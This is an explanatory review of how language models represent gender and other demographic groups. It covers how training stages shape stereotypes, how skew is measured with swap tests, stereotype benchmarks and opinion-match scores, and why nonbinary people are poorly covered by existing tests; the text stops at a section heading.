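# Debiasing and steering language models to represent gender and other demographic groups

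## What does it mean for a language model to represent a group?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to draft résumés, write stories and get advice. The models treat, portray and speak for some groups of people better than others, and two families of methods are meant to correct this. Debiasing means changing a model, its training data or its instructions to reduce unwanted differences in how it treats or portrays groups. Steering means making a model answer from the perspective of a named group, and steerability is how closely the steered model matches that group.

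Debiasing and steering can conflict, because much debiasing tries to reduce the effect of a person's gender on the output, while steering tries to increase it.

### Sex, gender and pronouns

Sex refers to biological characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive organs. The Australian Bureau of Statistics defines gender for the country's 2026 census as a person's social or cultural identity as a man, a woman or a nonbinary person. People often use the two words interchangeably, but *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the scientific advisory body in the United States, treats them as separate things to measure. A transgender person's gender differs from the sex on their original birth record, and a cisgender person's gender matches it. A nonbinary person is not exclusively a man or a woman. Some, but not all, nonbinary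 people also call themselves transgender.

Many nonbinary people go by singular "they", as in "Sam said they would call back". Others use neopronouns, which are recently coined sets such as xe, xem and xyr. According to *MISGENDERED* (2023), a full set has five forms, such as they, them, their, theirs and themself, and a model has to learn them all. Models have had little chance to do so. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns remain rare in training text, and "they" is also difficult because it can be singular or plural.

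### From raw text to chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training a chatbot, the model guesses each next word in an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. This rewards the model for matching the frequencies in the text. English Wikipedia contains "he" more than 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million times and "they", mostly as a plural, 4.9 million times, according to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021).

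A less visible skew is in who wrote the text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that online writing is rarely labeled with its author's gender or race. A model therefore learns about "a nonbinary person" from passages that mention nonbinary people, and outsiders may have written as many of those passages as nonbinary people did.

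Language models learn stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 snapshots of models saved during training. Their test items pair a stereotyped sentence with its opposite, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and the score is how often the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its intermediate snapshots, the score rose most steeply within the first 6.8% of pretraining and then levelled off. The model also tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the stereotyped word appeared near the group's name in the training text more often than chance would predict. This correlation was absent in the untrained model and consistently present from training step 2,000 onward.

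Leaving out a suspect source does not reliably fix this. Models trained without Reddit scored closer to even on gender in both tests Yahia and colleagues used, but their scores on race went up on one test and down on the other.

A pretrained model continues text and does not dependably follow requests. Instruction tuning, the next stage, trains it on requests paired with suitable replies, about 2.1 million pairs in the case of the newer OLMo 3. One would expect any new skew to come from those pairs. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, went looking for the link. They had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about people in fifteen jobs without stating anyone's gender. Compared with the pretrained version, instruction tuning multiplied the odds that the character was a woman by 2.31. After preference tuning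 the figure was 2.77, and after a last round of training on tasks with checkable answers it was 3.14. (If the pretrained model had picked women half the time for some job, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 76% of the time.)

Tuning added a general tilt toward women but left the job stereotypes in place. Carpenters were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries the most likely. The training pairs did not explain the tilt, since words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7% and mentions of the fifteen jobs mostly leaned male. The study covers only women and men.

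Preference tuning trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the classic version, in which paid annotators rank possible answers and the developer combines the rankings, by majority rule for example. A second model learns to predict the combined result, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the second model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferences. Skew can enter through the choice of annotators or the way their rankings are combined. If seven annotators in ten prefer one answer, majority rule records a preference for that answer and discards the other three annotators' preferences.

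This stage can also enlarge a skew left by an earlier one. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) had sixteen versions of four open models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid", and used a classifier to count continuations that portrayed the person negatively. In the pretrained Llama model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), these were 3.9 percentage points more common for transgender and nonbinary identities than for binary ones. Instruction tuning raised the gap to 12.3 points, and preference tuning after that left it at 13.1, although the preference data was meant to make models helpful and harmless. The effect of preference tuning can depend heavily on the starting point. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 8.0 when applied directly to the pretrained model, but the gap ended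 at 15.5 when instruction tuning came first.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compared how OpenAI's own models replied to users with typically female and typically male names. They found harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less often after reinforcement learning than before it. Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that the later stages of training left stereotyped preferences from pretraining mostly unchanged. These results can be reconciled, because the OpenAI team judged finished replies, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed sentences. A model could learn to keep an association out of its replies but still represent it internally. That is a guess, since the two teams worked on different models, but it would explain why stereotypes sometimes reappear when the task changes.

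A model's standpoint continues to form after training. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building up in layers: the training text, the tuning, a company's standing instructions, the application around the model and the live conversation. A demographic cue acts in the last layer. It is anything in the conversation that reveals or suggests the user's group, such as a name, a passing remark or an earlier message.

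### Three things called representation

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that bias is always relative to something, and that people seldom say what. They cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. They propose replacing the word with "positionality", the particular standpoint from which something is said. Even if we keep the word "bias", a claim of bias needs a standard, and people who complain that a model fails to represent a group may have any of three standards in mind.

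One meaning is equal treatment of users. Eloundou and colleagues call this first-person fairness and contrast it with fairness toward third parties, such as job applicants whom a system ranks. In their example of a failure, Mary and John send a model the same query, and it advises her to be a nurse and him to be a doctor.

Another meaning is fair portrayal, which concerns the people a text describes, regardless of who reads it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides failures of portrayal into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping presents members of a group as alike and different from everyone else, and treats the stereotyped trait as a mark of real membership, even when the stereotype is flattering. Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers its status. Erasure presents the social world as simpler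 than it is. A common example is an image-labelling system with no label for nonbinary people.

The last is expressing the views that members of a group actually hold. The test is opinion match, or how closely a model's answers to survey or rating questions agree with those of a reference group, the real people used for comparison. A model can fail by giving somebody else's opinions or by flattening, which means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are.

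A request for job advice shows how the three differ. Suppose a woman, a man and a nonbinary person, each with eight years in office administration, ask a chatbot which jobs to apply for and what salary to request. The chatbot has inferred their genders from earlier messages, but it gives them all the same reply, with the same jobs and the same salary, so it treats them equally. The reply also describes a typical day in each job, calling every manager "he" and every assistant "she". All three users therefore read the same gender stereotype, and none of the descriptions includes a nonbinary person.

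The nonbinary user then asks what other nonbinary people think about mentioning their gender at an interview. The chatbot responds with general encouragement that few nonbinary workers would recognise as their view, so it also fails on the third standard, opinion match. A developer could steer the model until its answers to that question matched a survey of nonbinary workers. The steered model would then pass on opinion match, but it could still suggest lower-paid jobs and so fail on equal treatment.

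Salary advice is a difficult case because an unequal answer may match the statistics. *Nonbinary and Transgender Identities and Earnings* (Carpenter, Feir and colleagues, 2026) linked the 2021 Canadian census to tax records and found that cisgender women, transgender women, transgender men and nonbinary people whose recorded sex at birth was male all earn significantly less than comparable cisgender men. A chatbot that told users in these groups to ask for less would accurately reflect the pay gaps and help to maintain them.

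In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue from cases like these that accuracy is the wrong final test of a portrayal. Accurate portrayals can still reinforce a harmful hierarchy, many groups have no fixed boundaries against which to judge accuracy, and it is unclear who has the authority to settle disputes over a portrayal. They would instead ask whether an output leaves people able to take part in society as equals, a standard they adapt from the political theorist Nancy Fraser. Their argument applies most strongly to steering, where success is measured by agreement with a reference group. That measurement is still useful, because without some record of what nonbinary people say, nobody could tell whether an answer reflects their views or an outsider's impression of them. Engelmann and Susser also call research that exposes misrepresentation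 valuable, though incomplete.

### Covering, following and matching views

Even if representing people only means expressing their views properly, a model can do this in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three separate aims for pluralistic alignment, the project of building AI systems that serve people who disagree.

An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model takes a question and a named perspective and gives a response that faithfully reflects that perspective. A distributional model gives each answer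 as often as a chosen population does. If P_H(y | x) is the share of people in that population who give answer y to question x, and P_M(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it, the aim is P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x) for every answer.

For the interview question, an Overton reply would lay out the case for mentioning one's gender early, for waiting until there is an offer and for leaving it out. A steerable model, told to answer as someone who puts job security first, would base its argument on that priority. If half of nonbinary workers favoured waiting, a distributional model would recommend waiting in about half of its runs. That is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a user who asks once would get advice chosen by chance.

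Sorensen and colleagues list advice among the natural uses of the Overton aim, reasoning that several views side by side encourage people to deliberate. They also note problems with each aim. Under the Overton aim, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a badly chosen range gives fringe positions undue weight. Steering a model toward a broad label can flatten the differences among the people it covers. A model that matches a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

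Preference tuning may also work against the distributional aim because, unlike pretraining, it doesn't reward a model for reproducing frequencies. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers before and after tuning, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. For respondents in the United States, the distance grew from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models are now old, but the distance grew in every model family tested on that survey.

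Researchers do not quite agree on whether personalisation, adapting a model to one person's values, is a kind of steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, keep it separate, because predicting what one user prefers does not show that a model represents the disagreements in a population. The separation seems right for advice, since a nonbinary person who asks about interviews may hold none of the views that are common among nonbinary people.

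Wu and Bodhwani also insist that each aim needs a second specification, namely whose answers count as correct. They show why with an invented example in which two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, A and B. People in the first group choose A with probability 0.8, and people in the second choose it with probability 0.2. The model swaps these probabilities, giving 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second.

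| | People who choose A | Model's probability of A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The error column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across the options. For the first group that is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. In the whole population, the share of people who choose A is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, and the model's figure is also 0.5. The two errors cancel, so a test on the whole population would show a perfect match. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have found a model that does it.

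Errors on a small group barely change the overall figure, even if they don't cancel out, because each group counts in proportion to its size. If nonbinary people make up 1% of a sample and the model misses their answers by 0.6, the overall figure moves by at most 0.006. Scoring each group separately avoids this problem, but the scores for small groups are imprecise. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1% is ten respondents, and a percentage based on ten people typically differs from the true one by about ten points.

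## How is skew measured, and whose views does a model reflect by default?

Researchers use a different kind of test for each standard of representation. They test equal treatment by swapping the group named in an otherwise identical prompt, and fair portrayal mostly with stereotype benchmarks. They test how well a model represents a group's views by comparing its answers with those of real respondents. This comparison can also reveal the model's default profile, the group whose judgments it matches best when the prompt names no group.

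### Swapping the group

In a swap test, a researcher changes only the group in the prompt. For example, the researcher might ask a chatbot the same salary question a hundred times as "Mary" and a hundred times as "John". If the suggested salaries differ on average by more than chance would explain, the name must be responsible, because nothing else changed. The OpenAI team used this method to compare replies to users with female and male names.

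Each prompt has to be repeated because a chatbot's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the salaries it suggests for one prompt have a standard deviation of $5,000, the average of 100 replies has a standard error of 5,000 / √100 = $500, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(500² + 500²), or about $707. An average gap of $500 between Mary and John could easily be chance, but a gap of $3,000 almost certainly is not.

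A name can suggest age, ethnicity and class as well as gender, so swapping a single pair of names is weak evidence of gender's effect. Swap tests also detect only differences, so they would miss the stereotyped job descriptions that all three users read in the earlier example. Not every difference is a fault, since a woman and a man who ask about heart attack symptoms may need somewhat different answers.

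### Stereotype benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers run on many models. *StereoSet* (2020) compares a stereotype with its opposite, like the tests that Yahia and colleagues used. By its standard, a model should assign equal probability to "Our housekeeper is a Mexican" and "Our housekeeper is an American". Each item also has an option that makes no sense in context, to catch models that avoid stereotypes only because they can't tell which sentences make sense.

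A model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype in half of the items, so the ideal score is 50%. CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark from 2020, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and has no nonsense option, but is scored the same way. On either benchmark, a model can score 50% while making opposite errors about different groups, because the errors cancel out, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

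*BBQ* (2021) tests a model's answers to questions instead of the probability it assigns to sentences. Each of its 58,492 examples gives a short context involving people from different groups, a question and three possible answers, one of which is that the answer is unknown. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) illustrates the scoring with the question "who is bad at math", to which "the girl" is the stereotyped answer. In the ambiguous version of an item, the context doesn't settle the question, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds the missing information. A model that still answers "the girl" when that information points to the boy is following the stereotype instead of the context.

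The bias score counts only the answers that name a person. If n is the number of those answers and b is the number that fit the stereotype, the scores are:

Disambiguated items: 2b/n − 1

Ambiguous items: (1 − accuracy) × (2b/n − 1)

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly says "unknown" 80 times and names somebody 20 times, and 15 of those 20 answers fit the stereotype. Then 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the score is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. *PakBBQ* (2025), a version adapted for Pakistan, explains that a positive score means the model leans toward stereotypes and a negative score means it leans against them.

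*MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on reducing risks during training, still uses BBQ and treats a bias score near zero as balanced behaviour. But a model can score zero on the ambiguous items either by always answering "unknown", which is correct, or by blaming the girl and the boy equally often and never answering "unknown", which is wrong every time. The bias score should therefore be read alongside accuracy, and *MASCRDM* reports both.

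Different benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) ran BBQ and StereoSet on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during preference tuning. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ but consistently preferred the stereotyped option on StereoSet, for every demographic group. A likely reason is that BBQ always includes a correct answer, which a capable model can find by reading carefully, while StereoSet offers only a stereotype, its opposite and nonsense. A good BBQ result may therefore show that a model can recognize when information is missing, without revealing much about which associations it has learned.

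Both benchmarks also cover only the stereotypes their designers thought to include. The BBQ team wrote every template around a documented bias, and *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the set covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States.

### Matching answers to real people

To measure how closely a model's opinions match those of a reference group, researchers take a question with ordered answers and calculate what share of the group chose each answer. They then get comparable shares from the model, usually by reading the probability it assigns to each answer letter, and measure how far apart the two distributions are.

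The total variation distance from the previous section is a poor choice here because it ignores the order of the answers. In an example from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), everyone in a group answers "a great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another on "not at all". The total variation distance is 1 for both models, although the first is much closer to the group.

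Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, solves this by counting how much probability must move and how many steps it must travel. For two distributions p and q on a scale with K points, it is

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, with k = K

where P₁ is the share at the first point, P₂ is the share at the first two points together, and so on, and Q is the same for the other distribution. Each term is the amount of probability that has to cross the boundary between one point and the next. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when all the probability has to travel from one end of the scale to the other. Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

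s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1)

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) applies this score to ratings of text. In one of its examples, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies, on a scale from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
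| Women's ratings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men, running share | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women, running share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If A counts as 0, E as 1 and the points between them are evenly spaced, the men and the women have the same mean, 0.375, so comparing means would miss how their answers differ. The men cluster around the middle of the scale, while two of the women saw no offence and one was very offended. The earth mover's distance between the two groups is 1.0, so s = 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75.

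The same calculation shows whose judgment a model is closer to. When the prompt named no group, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the five points probabilities of 0.00, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01. That is a distance of 0.97 from the men and 1.45 from the women, or scores of about 0.76 and 0.64. On this comment, the model's default was closer to the men. (It also found the comment more offensive than either group did.)

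A model's scores for two groups can differ by at most the distance between the groups divided by K − 1, which is 0.25 here, because earth mover's distance obeys the triangle inequality. Two groups that answer alike will therefore get similar scores from any model, even one that matches both badly.

A bigger weakness is the multiple-choice format, because people who ask a chatbot for advice get paragraphs. A model might pick the letter for "not offensive" but write a reply that treats the comment as hurtful. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether opinion match on multiple-choice questions carries over to dialogue. Occhipinti and colleagues checked that their instruction-tuned models put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five answer letters, which rules out hidden refusals, but they did not compare the letters the models chose with text the models wrote.

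### The first default profiles

Santurkar and colleagues popularized this kind of measurement by building OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The dataset includes the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The team tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete.

Each of the 60 groups matched the American public more closely than any of the models did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All the models were a poor match for people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, among others.

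Training on human feedback changed whose views the models reflected by default. The pretrained models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned toward liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. For example, the pretrained model davinci scored 0.801 for similarity to people with family incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 for those with $100,000 or more. A later tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.692 and 0.708 for the same two groups.

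The tuned model matched the views of both richer and poorer people worse than davinci did, and the loss was larger for poorer people, so the results don't show that tuning made the models better represent richer people's views. One cause of the worse match is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, as if everyone in a group agreed. On approval of Joe Biden, this made its answers more uniform than those of actual Democrats.

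The profile also varied by topic, since text-davinci-003's answers on religion aligned with those of conservatives. The gap between women and men, by contrast, was at most 0.010 in any of the nine models.

OpinionQA covers only the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in two international surveys and used it to test one of Anthropic's models. Their distance measure ignores the order of the answer options, so their scores are not comparable with those from OpinionQA. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

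The model's answers were also far less varied than any population's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Later work on the same questions also suggested that tuning affects whose views a model reflects. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared nine open models at different stages of training and found that their answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and closer to Americans' afterwards.

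Models don't always match the opinions of their home population most closely. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) ranks countries by how well DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched their opinions, and China was among the bottom six.

### Default profiles in newer models

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, 11 pretrained only and 12 instruction-tuned, on 7,210 texts. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive each text was, without being told to take anyone's perspective. The reference groups came from 971 people who had rated the same texts.

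Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated annotators. All the pretrained models and most of the tuned ones also matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. The gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for pretrained models and 0.047 for tuned ones. For a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 is a difference in distance of about 0.36 (0.089 × 4), which is like moving about a third of the probability by one point on the scale.

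Part of that gap comes from the data, because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a model either matches a single person's rating or doesn't. When the team kept just one random rating per group for each text, the pretrained models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but the racial gaps kept their direction in all twelve. So for tuned models, the order of the racial groups is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

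The education result is less stable. On offensiveness, nine of the twelve tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

The average gaps between women and men, the only genders compared, were under 0.01. A model's predictions can still be further from one gender's judgments than the other's on a particular text, as Llama's were for the Reddit comment, but these differences nearly cancel out over thousands of texts. Women and men in this dataset also gave almost the same average ratings, which may help explain the small gaps, though equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions.

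The most recent evidence on commercial models comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a Ghent University study. It compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. One Mistral model counts twice because it was tested at two reasoning settings. The team put each question to each model 20 times and kept the most common answer. If a person gave answer a, the model gave answer m and the question had R options, the match was 1 − |a − m|/R. Each respondent's score for a model was the average match across questions.

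Again, the models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes. The table gives the largest reported gaps on several dimensions.

| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.0385 |
| Women | Men | 0.0095 |

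On a five-point question, the gap between women and men is about a twentieth of a step (0.0095 × 5 ≈ 0.05). It had the same direction for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, where it was slightly reversed. Wightman and colleagues suggest that a few topics could explain the gap. Some questions are about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refuse to answer these or favour equal rights. If women in the survey are more likely than men to favour equal rights, the models will match women slightly better overall without being closer to them on anything else.

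The method has two limitations. The main analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions, so the results miss any skew on those subjects. The method also keeps only one answer per question, so the score doesn't measure whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a group. An answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to give middle answers, had the two highest overall scores (0.745 and 0.708). The team found that people's tendency toward extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups. Still, a model could score high because it is noncommittal rather than because it understands Europeans.

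### Reward models

If tuning on feedback moves the default toward educated and wealthy people, the reward model could be the cause. Elle measured seven open reward models directly. A reward model scores every option instead of choosing one, so Elle converted the scores into shares with the softmax function. An option with reward r gets a share equal to exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the options. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the shares are 73% and 27%.

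How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from a diverse set of users, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups better. On OpinionQA, when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For income groups it was 0.91.

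The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked highly. The tuned chatbots favoured different groups. The reward models' profile looks more like that of the old pretrained models than that of text-davinci-003 or the commercial models in the European comparison.

The result may be partly an artifact of the softmax step. When a reward model's scores are close together, softmax turns them into nearly equal shares, which tend to match any group whose answers are widely spread. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this kind of effect accounted for most of the gaps in their pretrained models, which also spread their probability widely. If Americans with less education or income give more varied answers to Pew's questions, reward models with close scores would match them best even without having learned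 anything about their views.

The reward models behind commercial chatbots may also have different profiles. Elle could test only open ones, and most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024.

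## How well do the tests cover genders other than women and men?

Most tests cover only women and men. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias published over ten years at four leading AI research venues. Gender was the most common subject, covered in 151 papers, and 138 of those treated it as strictly binary. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, in which over 93% did the same.

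Of the 138 papers, 114 mention the binary focus as a limitation, usually explaining that the labelled datasets and benchmarks contain only two genders. One paper says it used a binary setting "because of the limitation of the existing benchmarks". This explanation is slightly odd for the field as a whole, since 163 of the 189 papers introduced a new debiasing method or benchmark.

Some authors also defend the narrow focus by saying that gender is a convenient example and that they expect their results to carry over to other kinds of bias. The results may not carry over even to other genders. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, measured how strongly seven fill-in-the-blank language models linked personality and character words to gender. ALBERT showed no bias between women and men but was the most biased of the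 seven on neopronouns. RoBERTa-large was the most biased between women and men but showed little or no bias on neopronouns. These models are several generations old, but they show that a model can score well on bias between women and men and still be biased about other genders.

### Never asked, too few or left out

Nonbinary people can be missing from a dataset because nobody asked about them, too few took part, or researchers removed them. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

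A test's choice of groups can prevent it from covering genders other than women and men. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) used questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of American poll answers, and recruited human annotators to match the groups under study, which for gender were male and female. GlobalOpinionQA, which has the World Values Survey as one of its two sources, groups people only by country, according to *SimBench* (2025). One of GlobalOpinionQA's questions is whether men make better business executives than women do, but the dataset can't show how women, men or nonbinary people answered it.

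Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 models with human raters from a collection called DEMO. They removed any category with too few people to give stable results, which left man and woman as the only genders. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) set out to include nonbinary people in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, but they used US occupational statistics to sort 80 jobs into male and female ones by the share of women in each. This groups nonbinary workers with men, unless they were already recorded as women in the statistics.

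In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults chat with models instructed to sound more or less masculine or feminine, then rate how the models came across. The participants included 15 nonbinary people, 3 genderfluid people and 1 agender person. The researchers decided it would be irresponsible to plot such a small group's ratings beside those of 585 women and 450 men.

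| Data | Gender categories in use | Why there is no nonbinary group to compare |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* | Male, female | The study chose only these two |
| World Values Survey, in GlobalOpinionQA | None | The dataset groups people by country |
| DEMO, in Occhipinti and colleagues | Man, woman | The team removed sparse categories |
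| US occupational statistics, in Shan and colleagues | Share of women in each job | The figure has no separate place for them |
| Fadaei and colleagues' participants | Female, male, nonbinary, genderfluid, agender | Too few took part |

### The sampling problem

Adding a third box to the form solves only part of this. Suppose a survey panel has 10,000 members and 1% of them are nonbinary, which makes 100 people. If half of them agree with some statement, the margin of error is

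1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percentage points. (The margin of error is the distance from the true figure within which 95% of random samples would fall.) The true share could easily be 41% or 59%. For a group of 5,000, such as the women on the same panel, the margin is about 1.4 points.

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the survey would need 5,000 nonbinary people, and therefore a panel of 500,000, to bring their margin down to 1.4 points as well. In Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, the margin on a yes-or-no question would have been about 22 points for the 19 participants who were neither women nor men, compared with 4 points for the women.

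Datasets of ratings cover nonbinary people less well than surveys do, because each text gets only a few raters. The version of DEMO that Occhipinti and colleagues used has 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, or about six per text. If nonbinary people had supplied 1% of those ratings, or 434, at least 93% of the texts would have no nonbinary rating. For those texts, nobody could compare the spread of nonbinary people's ratings with that of another group.

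Researchers can get more nonbinary respondents by recruiting them directly instead of relying on a general sample, but this can't ensure that the respondents are typical of nonbinary people. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* recruited this way for a survey about language technology. None of its respondents were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, which the paper says severely limits its conclusions.

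### Testing pronouns

Some tests cover genders other than women and men, but they measure different things. A model can use a nonbinary person's pronouns correctly, portray the person fully or express views that nonbinary people hold, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, a story might always call a nonbinary plumber "they" but have the plumber talk only about gender. A more rounded story might still give the plumber opinions that few nonbinary people share.

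Pronouns are the easiest of the three to test, because a program can count them. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tests gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns. TANGO (2023), by Ovalle and colleagues, has 2,880 prompts that introduce somebody with a set of pronouns and let the model continue. If the continuation switches to another set, the model has misgendered the person. Models misgendered people who go by "he" or "she" less often than people who use other pronouns. Researchers have since extended pronoun tests to other languages, such as German in *GRUFF* (2026).

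*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how models rewrite texts, because people ask chatbots to do this more often than to finish a sentence. The researchers had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts about people with various names, titles, jobs and family roles, using "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each text into journalism or make it funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", and their choices followed stereotypes.

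One of the originals says of a Mrs. Thompson that "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o's news version keeps "they" in a quotation from a colleague but uses "she" in its own sentences. Gemini made a different mistake with an original that calls a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, "they". It wrote about a whole family of Jacksons.

Job titles raise a similar problem. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, asked four models to revise sentences from a friend's personal webpage that contained words such as "fireman", "firewoman" or "firefighter". When the models replaced a gendered word for a friend who was nonbinary or went by "they", the new word was nearly always neutral. For women and men, the models treated neutral words as optional. They also revised more often when the prompt stated the friend's gender or pronouns than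 when it only used a pronoun in passing. A test that explicitly gives everyone's pronouns may therefore overstate how careful a model is in ordinary use.

### An index of gender inclusivity

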